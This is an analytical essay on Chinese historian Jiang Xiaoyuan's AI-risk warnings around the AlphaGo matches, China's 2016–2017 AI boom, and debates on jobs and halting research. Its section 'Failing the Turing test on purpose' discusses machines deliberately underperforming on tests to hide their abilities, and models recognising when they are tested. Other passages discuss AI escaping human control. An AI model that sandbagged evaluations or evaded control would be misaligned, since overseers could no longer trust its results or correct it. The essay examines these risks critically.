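# Jiang Xiaoyuan's reaction to AlphaGo and the 2016 AI boom in China

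## Jiang Xiaoyuan, the AlphaGo match and China's AI boom

Jiang Xiaoyuan is a Chinese historian of science who has warned about artificial intelligence (AI) in newspapers and at public forums. In April 2015 he called AI and biological engineering the two most dangerous things people were doing. In July 2017 he told a forum audience that AI could eventually destroy humanity. Between those dates, enthusiasm for AI spread across China. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and the Chinese world number one, Ke Jie, in May 2017. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030.

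Jiang headed the Institute for the History of Science and Scientific Culture at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He and Wu Yan wrote a history of the Purple Mountain Observatory, which Wu Hui (2004), in *拉着滚动条读历史* ("Reading history with a scroll bar"), set against the much longer history of how people have understood the sky. Liu (2015), in *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will intelligent robots surpass humans?"), first published in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, reported that Jiang and Mu Yunqiu had just translated a selection of science fiction stories from the journal *Nature*. Ten or so of the stories involve AI, and most of those end absurdly. Jiang told Liu that the West seemed to have an unwritten rule that science fiction should question frontier research and imagine the bad futures it might bring. He had no AI research of his own to defend, and a newspaper probably wanted his opinion on AI because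 of this reading.

### Why Go was hard, and how AlphaGo played it

Computers had beaten the best chess players since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but took almost twenty years more to beat the best Go players. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins. Science and Technology Daily (2016) explained to Chinese readers on 10 March, the day after the match began, that a chess player has about 35 possible moves at each turn and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and almost 4 billion in Go.

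Go is also hard for computers because unfinished positions are difficult to judge, and a program has to judge them because it cannot search a game to its end. In chess, it can add up the values of the remaining pieces to get a rough but usable answer. Tian Yuandong, who worked at Facebook and had built a rival program, DarkForest, pointed out in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (2016) that this method doesn't work in Go. The machine-learning researcher Yu Kai added in the interview *余凯：具有决策能力的人工智能将改变世界* (2016) ("AI that can make decisions will change the world") that the judgement is also unstable, because one wrong move can lose the whole game while hardly changing the board.

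AlphaGo handled both problems by combining neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with an older search method. A "policy network", trained on records of expert games, scored each of the board's 361 points by how good a move there would be, which narrowed the choice of moves to examine. A "value network" estimated who would win from a given position. To train it, DeepMind had the program play 30 million games against itself and used only one position from each, so that the network would not memorise games. "Fast rollouts" gave a second estimate by playing a position out to the end with rough moves, each chosen about a thousand times faster than the policy network could choose one. Monte Carlo tree search combined these parts by building a tree of possible continuations, starting with the moves that the policy network scored highest. It valued the positions it reached by averaging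 the value network's estimate with the rollout's result. As it explored a move more often, it relied less on the policy network's score and more on the win rate it had found. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGo played better with both estimates than with either alone. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven, the full system on a single machine had a rating of 2,890. The rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without the rollouts.

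Yu and Tian already differed in emphasis in 2016 over how much AlphaGo had taught itself. Yu stressed that it could go on improving by playing against itself, without human records. Tian stressed that the policy network in the final system came straight from human games, that self-play served mostly to produce more training examples, and that there would have been no Go AI without the games players had accumulated over a thousand years. Tian's description seems more accurate for the version that played Lee Sedol.

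### What Chinese players expected

Tian recalls that many people had expected programs to need another ten to thirty years to catch up with top professionals. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, and DeepMind published its methods in *Nature* in January 2016. But Fan held only the second-lowest of the nine professional ranks, and his defeat did little to worry China's leading players. Nie Weiping, a revered veteran of Chinese Go, and Ke Jie both predicted in public that Lee Sedol would win easily, according to *奇点降临* ("The singularity arrives"), a 2016 essay in the journal *Science and Technology Review*. Lee himself said that anything less than a 5–0 win would count as failure. Another Chinese professional, Chang Hao, told *Xinmin Weekly* ten years later that he had expected a program to reach the level of a good amateur.

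The match opened in Seoul on 9 March 2016, and Lee resigned the first game that afternoon. Jiang Zhujiu, a Chinese player of the top rank, told Zhu Shiqi (2016) of Phoenix News that he had thought the computer might win the fifth game, because it would need time to learn. By 15 March AlphaGo had won 4–1. *人机对战再掀人工智能热议* (2016) ("Man against machine stirs up the AI debate again"), a survey in *Science and Technology Review* of earlier contests between people and machines, includes one held in China in 2006, which drew a far smaller audience than Lee's match. A computer from the Chinese firm Inspur beat five grandmasters of Chinese chess, 11 to 9.

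Lee's 78th move decided game four, the only game he won. When Tian gave the position to DarkForest, its policy network ranked that move 31st. AlphaGo's search looked first at moves with high scores, so it had probably not examined this one deeply enough. For more than ten moves afterwards, it still estimated that it was winning comfortably. Tian presents this only as a likely explanation, because DeepMind had not published the details.

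Jiang Xiaoyuan had told a similar story eleven months before the match. He had a board-game program on his computer that studied masters' games over the internet, and as it improved, he won less than 20 per cent of his games against it. Then he came across a trick from the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) that was missing from the online records, and his win rate rose to 70 per cent. The comparison is loose because Lee faced a vastly stronger opponent, but both men won with a move that the program's examples had barely prepared it for. His success did not reassure Jiang, because he wondered what would happen if such a program began to write its own rules for learning.

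Professional players quickly changed their minds about AlphaGo. On 16 March, Science and Technology Daily (2016) reported that most top Chinese and Korean players now conceded the program's strength. The Korean player Kim Ji-seok thought AlphaGo could give him a two-stone head start. Ke Jie, the exception, still believed he could beat it.

### The boom

The best-known account of what followed in China comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist and former president of Google China. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), he writes that the five games drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers and that the country fell overnight into an "artificial intelligence fever". He calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into the space race. Lee gives no source for the audience figure in that passage, and he does not make clear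 whether it counts separate people or adds up the audiences of the five games. The media anthropologist de Seta repeats the number in *CHINA.AI* (2020), but he draws on Lee's book, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Lee also invests in AI companies and had reason to make the boom sound dramatic.

The Fudan University computer scientist Wei Hui saw the same rush and disapproved of it. At a forum on 8 July 2017, which Wenhui Bao's *人工智能* (2017) printed ten days later, he said that Chinese companies had grasped the importance of AlphaGo only after it succeeded, and had then founded AI research departments one after another. He wanted fewer researchers swarming after each new foreign idea and leaving together once the fashion passed. The dates de Seta collects partly fit his description. Tencent founded its AI Lab in 2016, Kai-Fu Lee's investment firm set up an AI institute in the same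 year, and Alibaba opened a research academy in 2017. Baidu's AI laboratory, however, dates from 2014, and Wei recalled that the Shanghai World Expo of 2010 had used face recognition at its gates, comparing close to a million faces a day. China already had an AI industry before Lee Sedol played AlphaGo, so "overnight" exaggerates. The match seems to have increased the number of companies and officials who thought they had to take part.

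Students also wanted to learn AI. A machine-learning course at Tsinghua University with 60 places sometimes drew 120 people, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future*, and a Beijing company was selling an online class in deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo's networks, for $131. As a sign of China's standing in research, Wei noted that an American AI conference that clashed with the Chinese New Year had been postponed by a week so that Chinese scholars could come.

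By the spring of 2017 hardly anyone expected a human to win the rematch. An improved AlphaGo had played dozens of leading professionals online under the name Master, including Ke Jie, and had gone 60 games without a loss. Ke had earlier attributed the program's wins to raw calculation, but Zhu Yehua (2017) reported in *AlphaGo“出关”，新一轮人机对战来袭* ("AlphaGo comes out of seclusion") that he now credited it with a grasp of the whole board and an ability to keep learning. Kai-Fu Lee told a Beijing newspaper that the coming match no longer had any scientific meaning.

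The match had political significance. DeepMind organised the event with the China Go Association and the Chinese government, and held it in the canal town of Wuzhen from 23 to 27 May. Google had mostly been out of the Chinese market since 2010 and wanted to return. *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017), a Reuters report in Fortune, says that Chinese officials and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, Alphabet, watched the first game. Yet the authorities banned Chinese websites from covering the match live, even in written commentary. De Seta suggests that they feared the effect on national pride if an American company's program beat a Chinese champion. Ke lost all three games and was in tears. The South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo vanquishes world's top Go player, marking AI's superiority over human mind* quotes him as calling the program "perfect, flawless,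 without any emotions".

Less than two months later, the central government issued its national AI plan, which set targets for 2020 and 2025 and aimed at world leadership in theory, technology and applications by 2030. Around the time of the Wuzhen match, MIT Technology Review reported that the government had already pledged about $15 billion for the AI industry by 2018. Kai-Fu Lee writes that China accounted for 48 per cent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, ahead of the United States for the first time, and describes this as investors responding to the plan. The plan appeared only in July, so it is doubtful that all of that funding was a response to it. AlphaGo doesn't fully explain the plan either, because the government's five-year programme for emerging industries, which covered 2016 to 2020, had already named AI as a technology of strategic interest.

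The second match also sharpened a public argument about whether AI threatened people, which *Science and Technology Review* described that July in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017) ("Does AI threaten humans? Opinion splits in two"). More than 300 people attended the forum on 8 July, where Jiang sat on the panel with Wei and the brain scientist Lin Longnian. The newspaper Wenhui Bao billed the evening as humanities scholars against natural scientists. The chair, the sociologist Yu Hai, said that Ke Jie's defeat had made many people worry about human dignity. Wenhui Bao's second report on the event (2017) recorded that an engineer in the audience asked about a prediction the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari had made in Beijing two days earlier, that beings of flesh would gradually give way to inorganic ones.

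### Jiang's statements by date

The following statements date from before the Lee Sedol match to after the Ke Jie match. Jiang made none of them in March 2016 in reaction to Lee's defeat, and his 2017 statements do not show how he reacted at the time.

- **17 April 2015:** In Liu's article for Wenhui Bao, Jiang rejects the claim that AI can never surpass humans and names AI and biological engineering as the two most dangerous human undertakings.
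- **Late 2015:** *Science and Technology Review* reprints the article under a new title in a special issue for the World Robot Conference. Jiang's words are still those of April.
- **By July 2017:** Jiang publishes the book *今天让科学做什么* ("What should we let science do today?"), which sorts science and technology into four types. He places AI among the contested work that a country now has no choice but to do.
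- **8 July 2017:** At the forum that Wenhui Bao printed on 18 July, Jiang accepts the label "technological pessimist", warns of mass unemployment and of AI destroying humanity, and compares AI research to raising a tiger.

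## Why Jiang saw danger in machines that were still weak

When Jiang gave Wenhui Bao his views on AI in April 2015, no program had yet beaten a professional Go player on even terms. He said that people were still arguing about whether a program could pass for a human in conversation, and that AI was a long way from surpassing anyone. But he worried about what such machines would become and whether people would notice in time.

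### The timeline of 2015

Jiang used a common division of AI into three stages. Weak AI handles particular tasks, as a chess program does. Strong AI would match humans in general ability, and super AI would far exceed them. He told Wenhui Bao that the step from weak to strong might take decades. For the step from strong to super, he cited other people's forecasts, ranging from two to thirty years, but gave none of his own. He said everyone agreed that this step would be very fast. If people lost control of AI, the trouble would begin at the strong stage and be complete by the super stage.

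On this timetable, most of the time available to think about the problem comes while AI is still weak. This is probably the best short explanation of why Jiang warned about machines that could do so little.

His interviewer, Liu, gave the reasons for expecting the last step to be fast. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that computers would overtake humans in 2045, argued that a machine that reached the human level would soon exceed it, because it would combine human abilities with a computer's speed, memory and ease of sharing knowledge. The physicist Stephen Hawking feared an AI that redesigned itself faster and faster while slow biological evolution held humans back. Both arguments start from a machine that has already caught up with people, so they don't show how long catching up will take.

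"Everyone agreed" was also an exaggeration. In the same article Li Jie, who ran a centre for intelligent maintenance systems at the University of Cincinnati, denied that AI could learn anything outside the program people had written for it. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University, later argued in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025) ("Rethinking the continuity theory of AI") that the path from narrow to general to super AI is not fully continuous, and that one of the breaks comes where AI turns from a tool into an agent. If Yang is right, forecasts in years deserve less trust, but Jiang's worry would largely remain, since progress with breaks in it would be harder to see coming.

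Some people thought that AI could never surpass its makers. Jiang replied that no theorem forbids it and that children are often cleverer than their parents. His reply answers their claim but gives no reason to expect AI to surpass people soon. On timing, he argued that nobody can foresee a technical breakthrough, so it might come quickly. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student in the history of science at Jiang's university, also reasoned from what scientists didn't know, but reached the opposite conclusion. They could not yet explain the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons, so he thought a machine that copied the 100 billion in a human brain was very remote. Chen's argument applies only to AI that works by copying the brain. Deep learning does not work that way, and Wei Hui told the 2017 forum that its resemblance to the brain was far-fetched.

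Jiang thought a programmer could fix the board-game program's weakness against the Ming trick by adding a rule that it should learn from its opponent after several defeats. It would frighten him if a program produced such a rule by itself, because it would then have begun to learn independently. He admitted that the idea was speculative and that evidence would be hard to find.

DeepMind's engineers set up the games AlphaGo played against itself and defined what counted as winning. Yu Kai counted this self-play as one of the program's two innovations, and the 2016 essay "The singularity arrives" went as far as calling AlphaGo a new species that keeps evolving by itself. But the program got better at a task the engineers had chosen, by a procedure they had written, which is much closer to Li Jie's description than to the case Jiang found frightening.

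It is unclear what Jiang thought the victory of March 2016 had shown. His 2015 remarks predate it, and he does not mention AlphaGo in Wenhui Bao's two reports of the 2017 forum, although the chair brought it up near the start.

### Lucy and the stories from *Nature*

Jiang used *Lucy*, Luc Besson's 2014 film about a woman who gains the use of more and more of her brain, to show how fast the last step, from strong AI to super AI, might go. He said that although the film imagines a human brain, Lucy's development is a diagram of that step, because her knowledge swells once she crosses a certain line. The film illustrates his point well but is not evidence for it, since Besson could make Lucy learn as quickly as the plot needed.

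Jiang stressed that the stories he and Mu Yunqiu translated from *Nature* were by writers in the mainstream of Western science fiction. Liu took the uneasy tone of the AI stories as a sign that fear of AI was not groundless, but writers who follow the unwritten rule Jiang described will invent bad endings for harmless technologies too.

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan, has made the fullest case against learning about AI from the cinema. Xu's *The Deviation of Hermeneutics* (2022) starts from a difficulty that every filmmaker faces. A drama needs characters the audience can feel for, and the real content of AI is mathematics that nobody can film; viewers would not sit through a five-minute explanation of a neural network. So the filmmaker turns the machine into a character. According to Xu, audiences then pick up three false beliefs:

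- AI normally comes in the shape of a humanoid robot.
- AI can have a god's-eye view of everything and use it to oppress people.
- AI easily learns to talk and feel as humans do.

Xu doesn't mention Jiang or *Lucy*, and leaves out written fiction because films reach more people. How far the criticism applies to Jiang has to be judged case by case.

In 2015 Jiang used fiction to argue that AI would not need a robot's body, so the complaint about robots does not apply to his argument. Isaac Asimov had written that a robot the size of a person could be only so intelligent, because its body had room for only so much computer. Jiang thought the internet had removed that limit, because a connected machine can draw on resources outside its own body. Citing the film *Eagle Eye* and the television series *Person of Interest*, he suggested that such an AI could control thousands of computers, order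 the parts it needed and have them assembled. Although he drew this possibility from fiction, one can discuss it without relying on those stories.

The complaint about the god's-eye view does apply to *Lucy*. Xu argues that calculating power is not knowledge. To compute a missile's path, for example, someone must first have a sound theory of how air behaves, which takes a scientific community long work to develop. *Lucy* shows knowledge pouring in once a threshold is passed. Both the film and Jiang leave out where that knowledge comes from. But Xu goes too far in claiming that no AI can exceed the present upper limit of human wisdom. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

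Xu's strongest objection to Jiang concerns emotion. Jiang had reasoned that a program whose conversation relaxes a customer must know something about feeling, and that emotion might appear once a machine became complex enough. Xu answers that recognising an emotion is different from having one. Engineers can train a system on labelled photographs to identify happy faces reliably without the system ever feeling happy. Jiang's only explanation of how a machine might go from recognising emotion to having it was that the machine would be "complex". His main worry, however, does not depend on machines having emotions. In Hawking's version of the danger, as *Science and Technology Review* reported it in 2016, a very capable AI would harm people indirectly and without malice, by being good at pursuing goals that differ from theirs.

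People outside the humanities also cited films. At the 2017 forum, Wei Hui argued that AI research should stop short of human consciousness. His two examples were *I, Robot* and Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, both of which Xu later criticised.

### The driverless car and the tiger

The forum on 8 July 2017 closed a Wenhui Bao lecture series on space, the polar regions, the deep sea and the internet, which the organisers called the "four great unknown territories". Wei lectured first, on AI twenty years after Deep Blue. He then joined Jiang, Lin Longnian and the chair, Yu Hai, for a round table titled "How do we shake hands with 'us'?"

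Wei had acknowledged the risks in his lecture, listing unequal access to the technology, lost jobs, leaks of private data, and drones and driverless cars that might go out of control or be hacked. He also noted on a slide that when a driverless car causes an accident, there is nobody to convict. Jiang asked what Wei thought he could do about the harm, since he could see it.

Wei's answer, printed in Wenhui Bao, was that researchers still had only a shallow understanding of these harms, so they would keep pushing the technology forward. Jiang asked whether he saw a problem in that. Wei agreed that there was one, and described an idea connected with the 2016 consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. A driverless car has to detect whether a traffic light is red or green, but other red and green things on the street can confuse its camera. A designer might therefore give every junction its own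 internet address, so that the car could find its position by satellite, look up the junction online and read the state of the light there. Wei said this was perfect in theory, but anyone who hacked the website could change the signal and cause a crash. The designer would still want to try the method, he said, because nobody had tried it before.

Jiang thanked him for "a very vivid answer" and offered a comparison he said he had used before. A Chinese idiom warns that whoever raises a tiger is asking for trouble. Jiang said that people trust to luck with AI because the tiger is still small and a long way from eating anyone. He asked whether it would not be more reasonable to think through the dangers before deciding whether to keep a tiger.

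He never set the argument out in steps. The following reconstruction joins what he said at the forum to what he had told Wenhui Bao two years earlier:

1. AI is still far from surpassing humans (2015).
2. Nothing rules out that it will surpass them, and the breakthrough could come without warning (2015).
3. An AI that had done so could escape human control (2015) and in the end destroy humanity (2017).
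4. People may not recognise the signs until it is too late to act (2015).
5. The people who build AI will carry on for as long as the risk looks small (Jiang's complaint in 2017, which Wei's answer supported).
6. Therefore people should weigh the dangers and decide whether to develop AI while it is still weak (2017).

Jiang's argument works even if AI is unlikely to destroy humanity, because a modest chance of losing everyone would be reason enough to think before going on. He did tell the forum that some technologies have to be stopped at the source, but the tiger argument by itself doesn't justify a ban. It only supports deciding early whether to continue.

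The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, because if a dangerous AI gave clear signs in good time, people could safely let it develop and watch it. Jiang supported this premise with little more than a conjecture about machines that hide their abilities. The driverless car example doesn't support it, because Wei saw that danger in advance. The example instead illustrates the fifth premise, that a designer can know how a system will fail and build it anyway.

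The comparison also has a weakness. People know what a tiger cub becomes because they have seen grown tigers, but nobody has seen a super AI. And a cub grows whatever its owner intends, while AI improves because people keep working on it, so in principle they could stop at any point. Jiang would presumably have cited Wei in reply.

Wei answered Jiang's tiger comparison directly but briefly, saying that while a risk is small or still controllable, researchers think more about whether a technology is challenging and feasible. This is surely an accurate description of how engineers behave, and with it Wei conceded the premise Jiang most needed from him. As a policy, it depends on somebody noticing when the risk stops being small. Wei did want research to brake when it reached the simulation of consciousness, so both men thought AI research should have a limit. Wei would have let research continue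 until it reached that limit, but Jiang doubted that anyone would be watching for it.

A man from the aerospace industry suggested that humans and machines could perhaps evolve together instead of being opponents. Jiang rejected the idea, according to Wenhui Bao's report of the audience discussion (2017). He argued that people know who they are through their memories, and that implanted memory was among the first things advocates of merging with machines discussed. Someone who could implant memories could control people's thoughts, and those people might no longer know who they were. Jiang suspected that merging would only be a gentle way of eliminating humanity. His argument applies only to memory implants, though, and a person could work closely with a machine without having one.

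### From Go to everything else

Many people took AlphaGo's victory as proof that AI was advancing fast. Wei rejected that reading in March 2016, telling China News Service that the match meant little for the development of AI. He said that solving Go did not mean similar techniques could solve other problems. Understanding language and images, reasoning, and making decisions all remained unsolved, he said, and people were exaggerating the progress.

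In his 2017 lecture he explained why Go was a special case. The board is regular and finite, the rules are completely clear, and players have left a huge stock of games in a standard format. Few real problems are like that. Wei's counterexample was getting an egg out of unfamiliar packaging. A person thinks of several ways to do it, considers how each might fail and picks the safest, without any earlier examples to learn from. If the package held bolts, which don't break, the same person would simply pull.

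He added some tests that computers of the time failed. One was an old school puzzle that asks how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage with 10 heads and 30 legs. A computer solves the equations instantly (five of each), but Wei said it would fail if given the puzzle in words. A program that had taken the mathematics paper of China's university entrance exam the month before scored only 105 points, he said, because so many of the questions were in prose. Image search was similarly narrow. It could find photographs of Shanghai's Oriental Pearl Tower but failed on a pencil sketch of it.

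These tests are now out of date. By 2026 ordinary chatbots could solve the puzzle as Wei worded it and recognise a drawing of a famous building, and AI agents were finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Xu's article went out of date even sooner. In August 2022 Xu wrote that a chatbot prepared to talk about the weather could not be expected to discuss philosophy. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could discuss both.

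Wei was still right that the match alone was poor evidence that general ability was close, and a careful observer could have said so in 2016 without contradicting anything that had happened by then. AlphaGo never learned to read. The systems that now handle language and images grew mainly out of models trained on huge amounts of text and pictures, although, like AlphaGo, they also use neural networks and learning by trial and error.

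The later progress matters more to Jiang's argument than the match does. It makes the second premise much easier to believe, since the obstacles Wei listed turned out to be temporary and most were overcome within a decade. It does not establish the third premise. A machine that can read, draw and reason is more useful, and more dangerous in the wrong hands, but new abilities alone don't show whether people would lose control of it.

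### Failing the Turing test on purpose

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by conversation. The machine passes if a questioner exchanging written messages with it and a person cannot reliably tell which is which. The test is appealing as a warning, because people would know to be careful once a machine passed.

Jiang thought that there might be no warning. In 2015 he said that if AI ever did rebel, the machines would certainly agree among themselves never to pass the Turing test, so as not to put humans on their guard. He repeated the idea more cautiously at the 2017 forum, as something that an AI with bad intentions might do. He raised it immediately after Wei proposed stopping at consciousness, and it is a good objection to that proposal, because a rule to stop at a certain point is useless if the machine can conceal that it has reached that point.

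The basic logic is sound, because a test measures ability only if the candidate is trying. A machine that fails may be unable to pass, or it may have chosen to fail. To fail deliberately, it would need a goal that conflicts with its makers' goals, an understanding that it is being tested and that passing would have consequences, and enough self-control to fail convincingly. Jiang's version adds a secret agreement between machines, which is the least plausible part and is unnecessary, since a single machine could hide its abilities.

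The conjecture is weak because it fits any result. A machine that fails because it is stupid looks just like one that fails because it is cunning, so failure is not evidence of cunning. If people took the conjecture as a reason for suspicion, they would have to suspect every weak program. It is more useful as advice that examiners should look for signs that a system is deliberately underperforming, and should not treat one bad score as proof of safety.

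In 2015 even the least demanding of these conditions, a machine that knows it is being tested, existed only in fiction. By 2026 AI developers were reporting that some models showed signs of recognising when they were being tested. Examiners can therefore no longer assume that a machine behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily want to fail it, and it might behave differently for innocent reasons, such as having seen similar questions in training.

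## Jobs, rivalry between states and whether research can be stopped

At the 2017 forum, Jiang also briefly described how unemployment could lead to the destruction of humanity, even if no machine had hidden intentions.

### Are the new jobs among the 90 per cent?

Jiang said that when the public worries about AI causing mass unemployment, AI experts give the classic answer that a new technology destroys old jobs but creates new ones. But they also say, he added, that AI will be able to take over more than 90 per cent of jobs, and he asked whether that figure includes the new ones.

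Suppose a town has 1,000 jobs, AI can do 900 of them, and employers replace people wherever they can. That leaves 100 jobs for people. If AI also creates 300 new jobs, how much they help depends on how many of them AI can do as well.

| Share of the new jobs that AI can do | Jobs left for people | New jobs needed to get back to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 900 |
| Half | 250 | 1,800 |
| 90 per cent | 130 | 9,000 |

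In the bottom row, only one new job in ten goes to a person, so replacing 900 lost jobs takes 9,000 new ones.

Jiang's question is damaging only if the bottom row is roughly right, meaning AI can do new jobs about as easily as old ones. He assumed this without arguing for it. An expert who meant 90 per cent of today's jobs could consistently reply that the new jobs are not among them. That reply worked well for earlier machines, since a power loom could weave cloth but not repair looms. An expert who meant 90 per cent of all the jobs that will exist at some future date could not give that reply.

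Jiang did not name anyone who had said both things. Two days after the forum, Wang Feiyue and Yi Jianqiang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the *People's Daily* something close to the first. Wang said that workers in places that had really adopted AI had changed roles rather than lost their jobs, because people still had to monitor the system and guide the process. Yi expected some disruption but thought that work would take new forms. *Science and Technology Review* reported both answers but did not quote either man on a figure of 90 per cent.

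Economists have since examined the assumption Jiang left out. *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间* ("AI's capacity to teach itself, the shock to employment and statutory working hours"; Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li, 2026) starts from a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which production is a range of tasks. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, while innovation adds new tasks that people do better, and the demand for labour depends partly on the balance between the two. Bai and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier automation because it can teach itself. When they add this ability to the model, the expected effect on jobs worsens. That gives Jiang some support, since a machine that learns may not leave new tasks to people for long. But the result is theoretical and doesn't show how fast AI will take over new tasks in practice.

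The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Wang Feiyue returned to the subject in late 2025 with *渲染AI带来的就业焦虑,大可不必* ("There is no need to play up job anxiety over AI"), in which he flatly denies that AI will leave people unemployed. He nevertheless reports that customer service, software and similar jobs for Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 per cent within a few years, and that Hollywood's film workforce had shrunk from 150,000 to 100,000 in one year. Wang suspects that in many such cases people blame AI for ordinary changes in an industry, and he expects activities that nobody now counts as work to become jobs. He may be right about Hollywood, where the fall could have several causes. The fall among young Americans is harder to dismiss, although it is far smaller than a loss of 90 per cent of all jobs.

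Any work that AI leaves to people may depend on personal contact, as Kai-Fu Lee suggested in Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026). This does not settle whether there would be enough such work for everyone.

### Robots that only save money

Jiang also gave practical advice on jobs. He told the forum that China led the world in using industrial robots, but that encouraging their use before society was ready would cause trouble later. Officials could consider robots that improved production technology, he said, but local governments should not encourage robots whose only purpose was to cut costs, let alone write policies to promote them, because the losses might exceed the gains.

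Jiang's opposition to subsidies for robots has a sound economic basis. A factory that replaces its workers keeps the savings on wages, while the workers, their families and the local government bear much of the cost. Automation may therefore be profitable for the firm but a loss for the town, and a subsidy would make that more likely. Jiang was also asking for very little, since firms could still buy robots with their own money.

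Applying the advice would be harder. Si Lu, a personnel manager at a power equipment company, told the forum about its solar panel factory in Hangzhou, where robot arms had taken over much of the product monitoring. One workshop had gone from more than 300 people to 80. Efficiency had risen, and the company now wanted workers who could program, read the machines' data and adjust the process. But Si thought workers were less painstaking than they had been twenty or thirty years before, and said faults often slipped through. An official could call this an improvement in technology or a cut in the wage bill, and the company would obviously prefer the first. The case also partly supports both sides of the argument about jobs. The 80 who stayed had changed roles, much as Wang Feiyue said, but at least 220 positions had gone.

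Wei Hui replied that many factories could not find enough people. Migrant workers went home for the Chinese New Year, and manufacturers in Zhejiang province were desperate for machines to fill the gaps. A robot does not put anyone out of work if it fills a job that nobody will take. Officials deciding whether to support a purchase would probably find it more useful to ask whether the factory can recruit than to guess at its motives. Wei was also sceptical about the wider forecasts. He cited a prediction, which he credited to Hawking, that machines would take over half of 750 occupations within twenty years, and said it badly underestimated the complexity of jobs such as driving a taxi or guiding tourists.

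### From unemployment to extinction

Jiang said that widespread unemployment would inevitably make society unstable, that the instability would be irreversible, and that AI might eventually even destroy humanity. He explained only how unemployment would cause instability. According to Wenhui Bao, he replied to Si that some people expected those without work to live more comfortably or turn to creative pursuits, but that the unemployed might also use their unlimited time to accumulate discontent. He added that he doubted existing institutions and moral habits could cope with a society in which most people did not work.

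This is plausible, but "inevitably" and "irreversible" are justified only if nothing a government does will make enough difference. Chinese economists have proposed several responses. The labour economist Cai Fang, in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, accepts that disruption is inevitable and wants China to prepare by improving its welfare system and reforming household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official place of residence. Bai and colleagues propose cutting the legal working week in planned stages. Suppose 100 people work 40 hours a week and AI takes over a quarter of the hours. The remaining 3,000 hours could employ 75 people full time, or all 100 for 30 hours each. The remedy gets weaker as AI does more. If AI took over 90 per cent of the hours, each person would work four hours a week, and most people would need an income from something other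 than wages. Jiang could reasonably doubt that governments would manage such a change in time, but he would need to give reasons for thinking they would fail.

At the forum, Jiang did not explain how instability would lead to human extinction. Riots and revolutions have brought down governments without threatening the species. Disorder might even slow AI development, because the industry depends on reliable electricity and chip factories. Jiang would have to explain how turmoil would give a dangerous AI an opportunity, perhaps because a desperate government puts machines in charge of the police and the army.

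Unemployment and extinction are better treated as separate dangers. *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, an article by the management scholar Xie (2025), has a title that describes one combination left out of Jiang's chain linking the two. AI could escape control while nearly everyone still had a job, or it could take most jobs while remaining obedient. Jiang's worries about jobs and loss of control therefore both stand, even though the chain linking them fails.

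### "Stopped at the source"

Yu Hai, the chair, responded that an AI that wiped out humanity would violate the highest principle, which is existence. "Not necessarily," said the brain scientist Lin Longnian, who put the chance that we would destroy the machines at 50 per cent and the chance that they would destroy us at 50 per cent. Lin gave no basis for these figures, and two possible outcomes are not necessarily equally likely. He also left out the possibility that neither side destroys the other. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone should develop such machines. He said the harmful edge of the double-edged sword was outgrowing the useful one, so some technologies had to be stopped at the source.

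Lin answered that if China stopped, American and British scientists would only speed up. He said a country that halted its science would either end up like the China of a hundred years earlier, backward and therefore beaten, or be wiped out. This is the best argument anyone on the panel made against Jiang, but it is a good reason only for China not to stop alone, and doesn't count against countries stopping together. If the worst outcome for each country is to stop alone, neither will stop without confidence that the other will too, even if both would prefer that everyone stopped. Lin's fear of falling behind is therefore also a motive for seeking an agreement that each side can check.

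Such an agreement has been slow to come. An essay published by the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (CISS, 2025) complains that experts identify shared risks and sign declarations at conference after conference, but fierce competition resumes as soon as the panels end. According to the same centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"), the Chinese and American leaders agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, which are a necessary start but don't limit either country's research.

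Some Chinese researchers now make arguments close to Jiang's. Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on the risks of AI") that existing governance could hardly contain the future risks of AI, partly because no area was off limits to innovation. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi discusses why safety should come first. The interview took place after an open letter called for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. Such a ban is narrower than Jiang's phrase suggests, since it would not apply to ordinary AI.

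Lin also replied that science will always be a double-edged sword, and that the people who use it cause the harm, not the scientists. This was an old dispute in China. In *科学不是人* ("Science is not a person"), Liu Huajie (2010), a philosopher at Peking University, attacked the popular science writer Zhang Kaixun for saying that science and technology were mere tools, without values or responsibility of their own. Liu thought science and people were too deeply connected to separate in this way.

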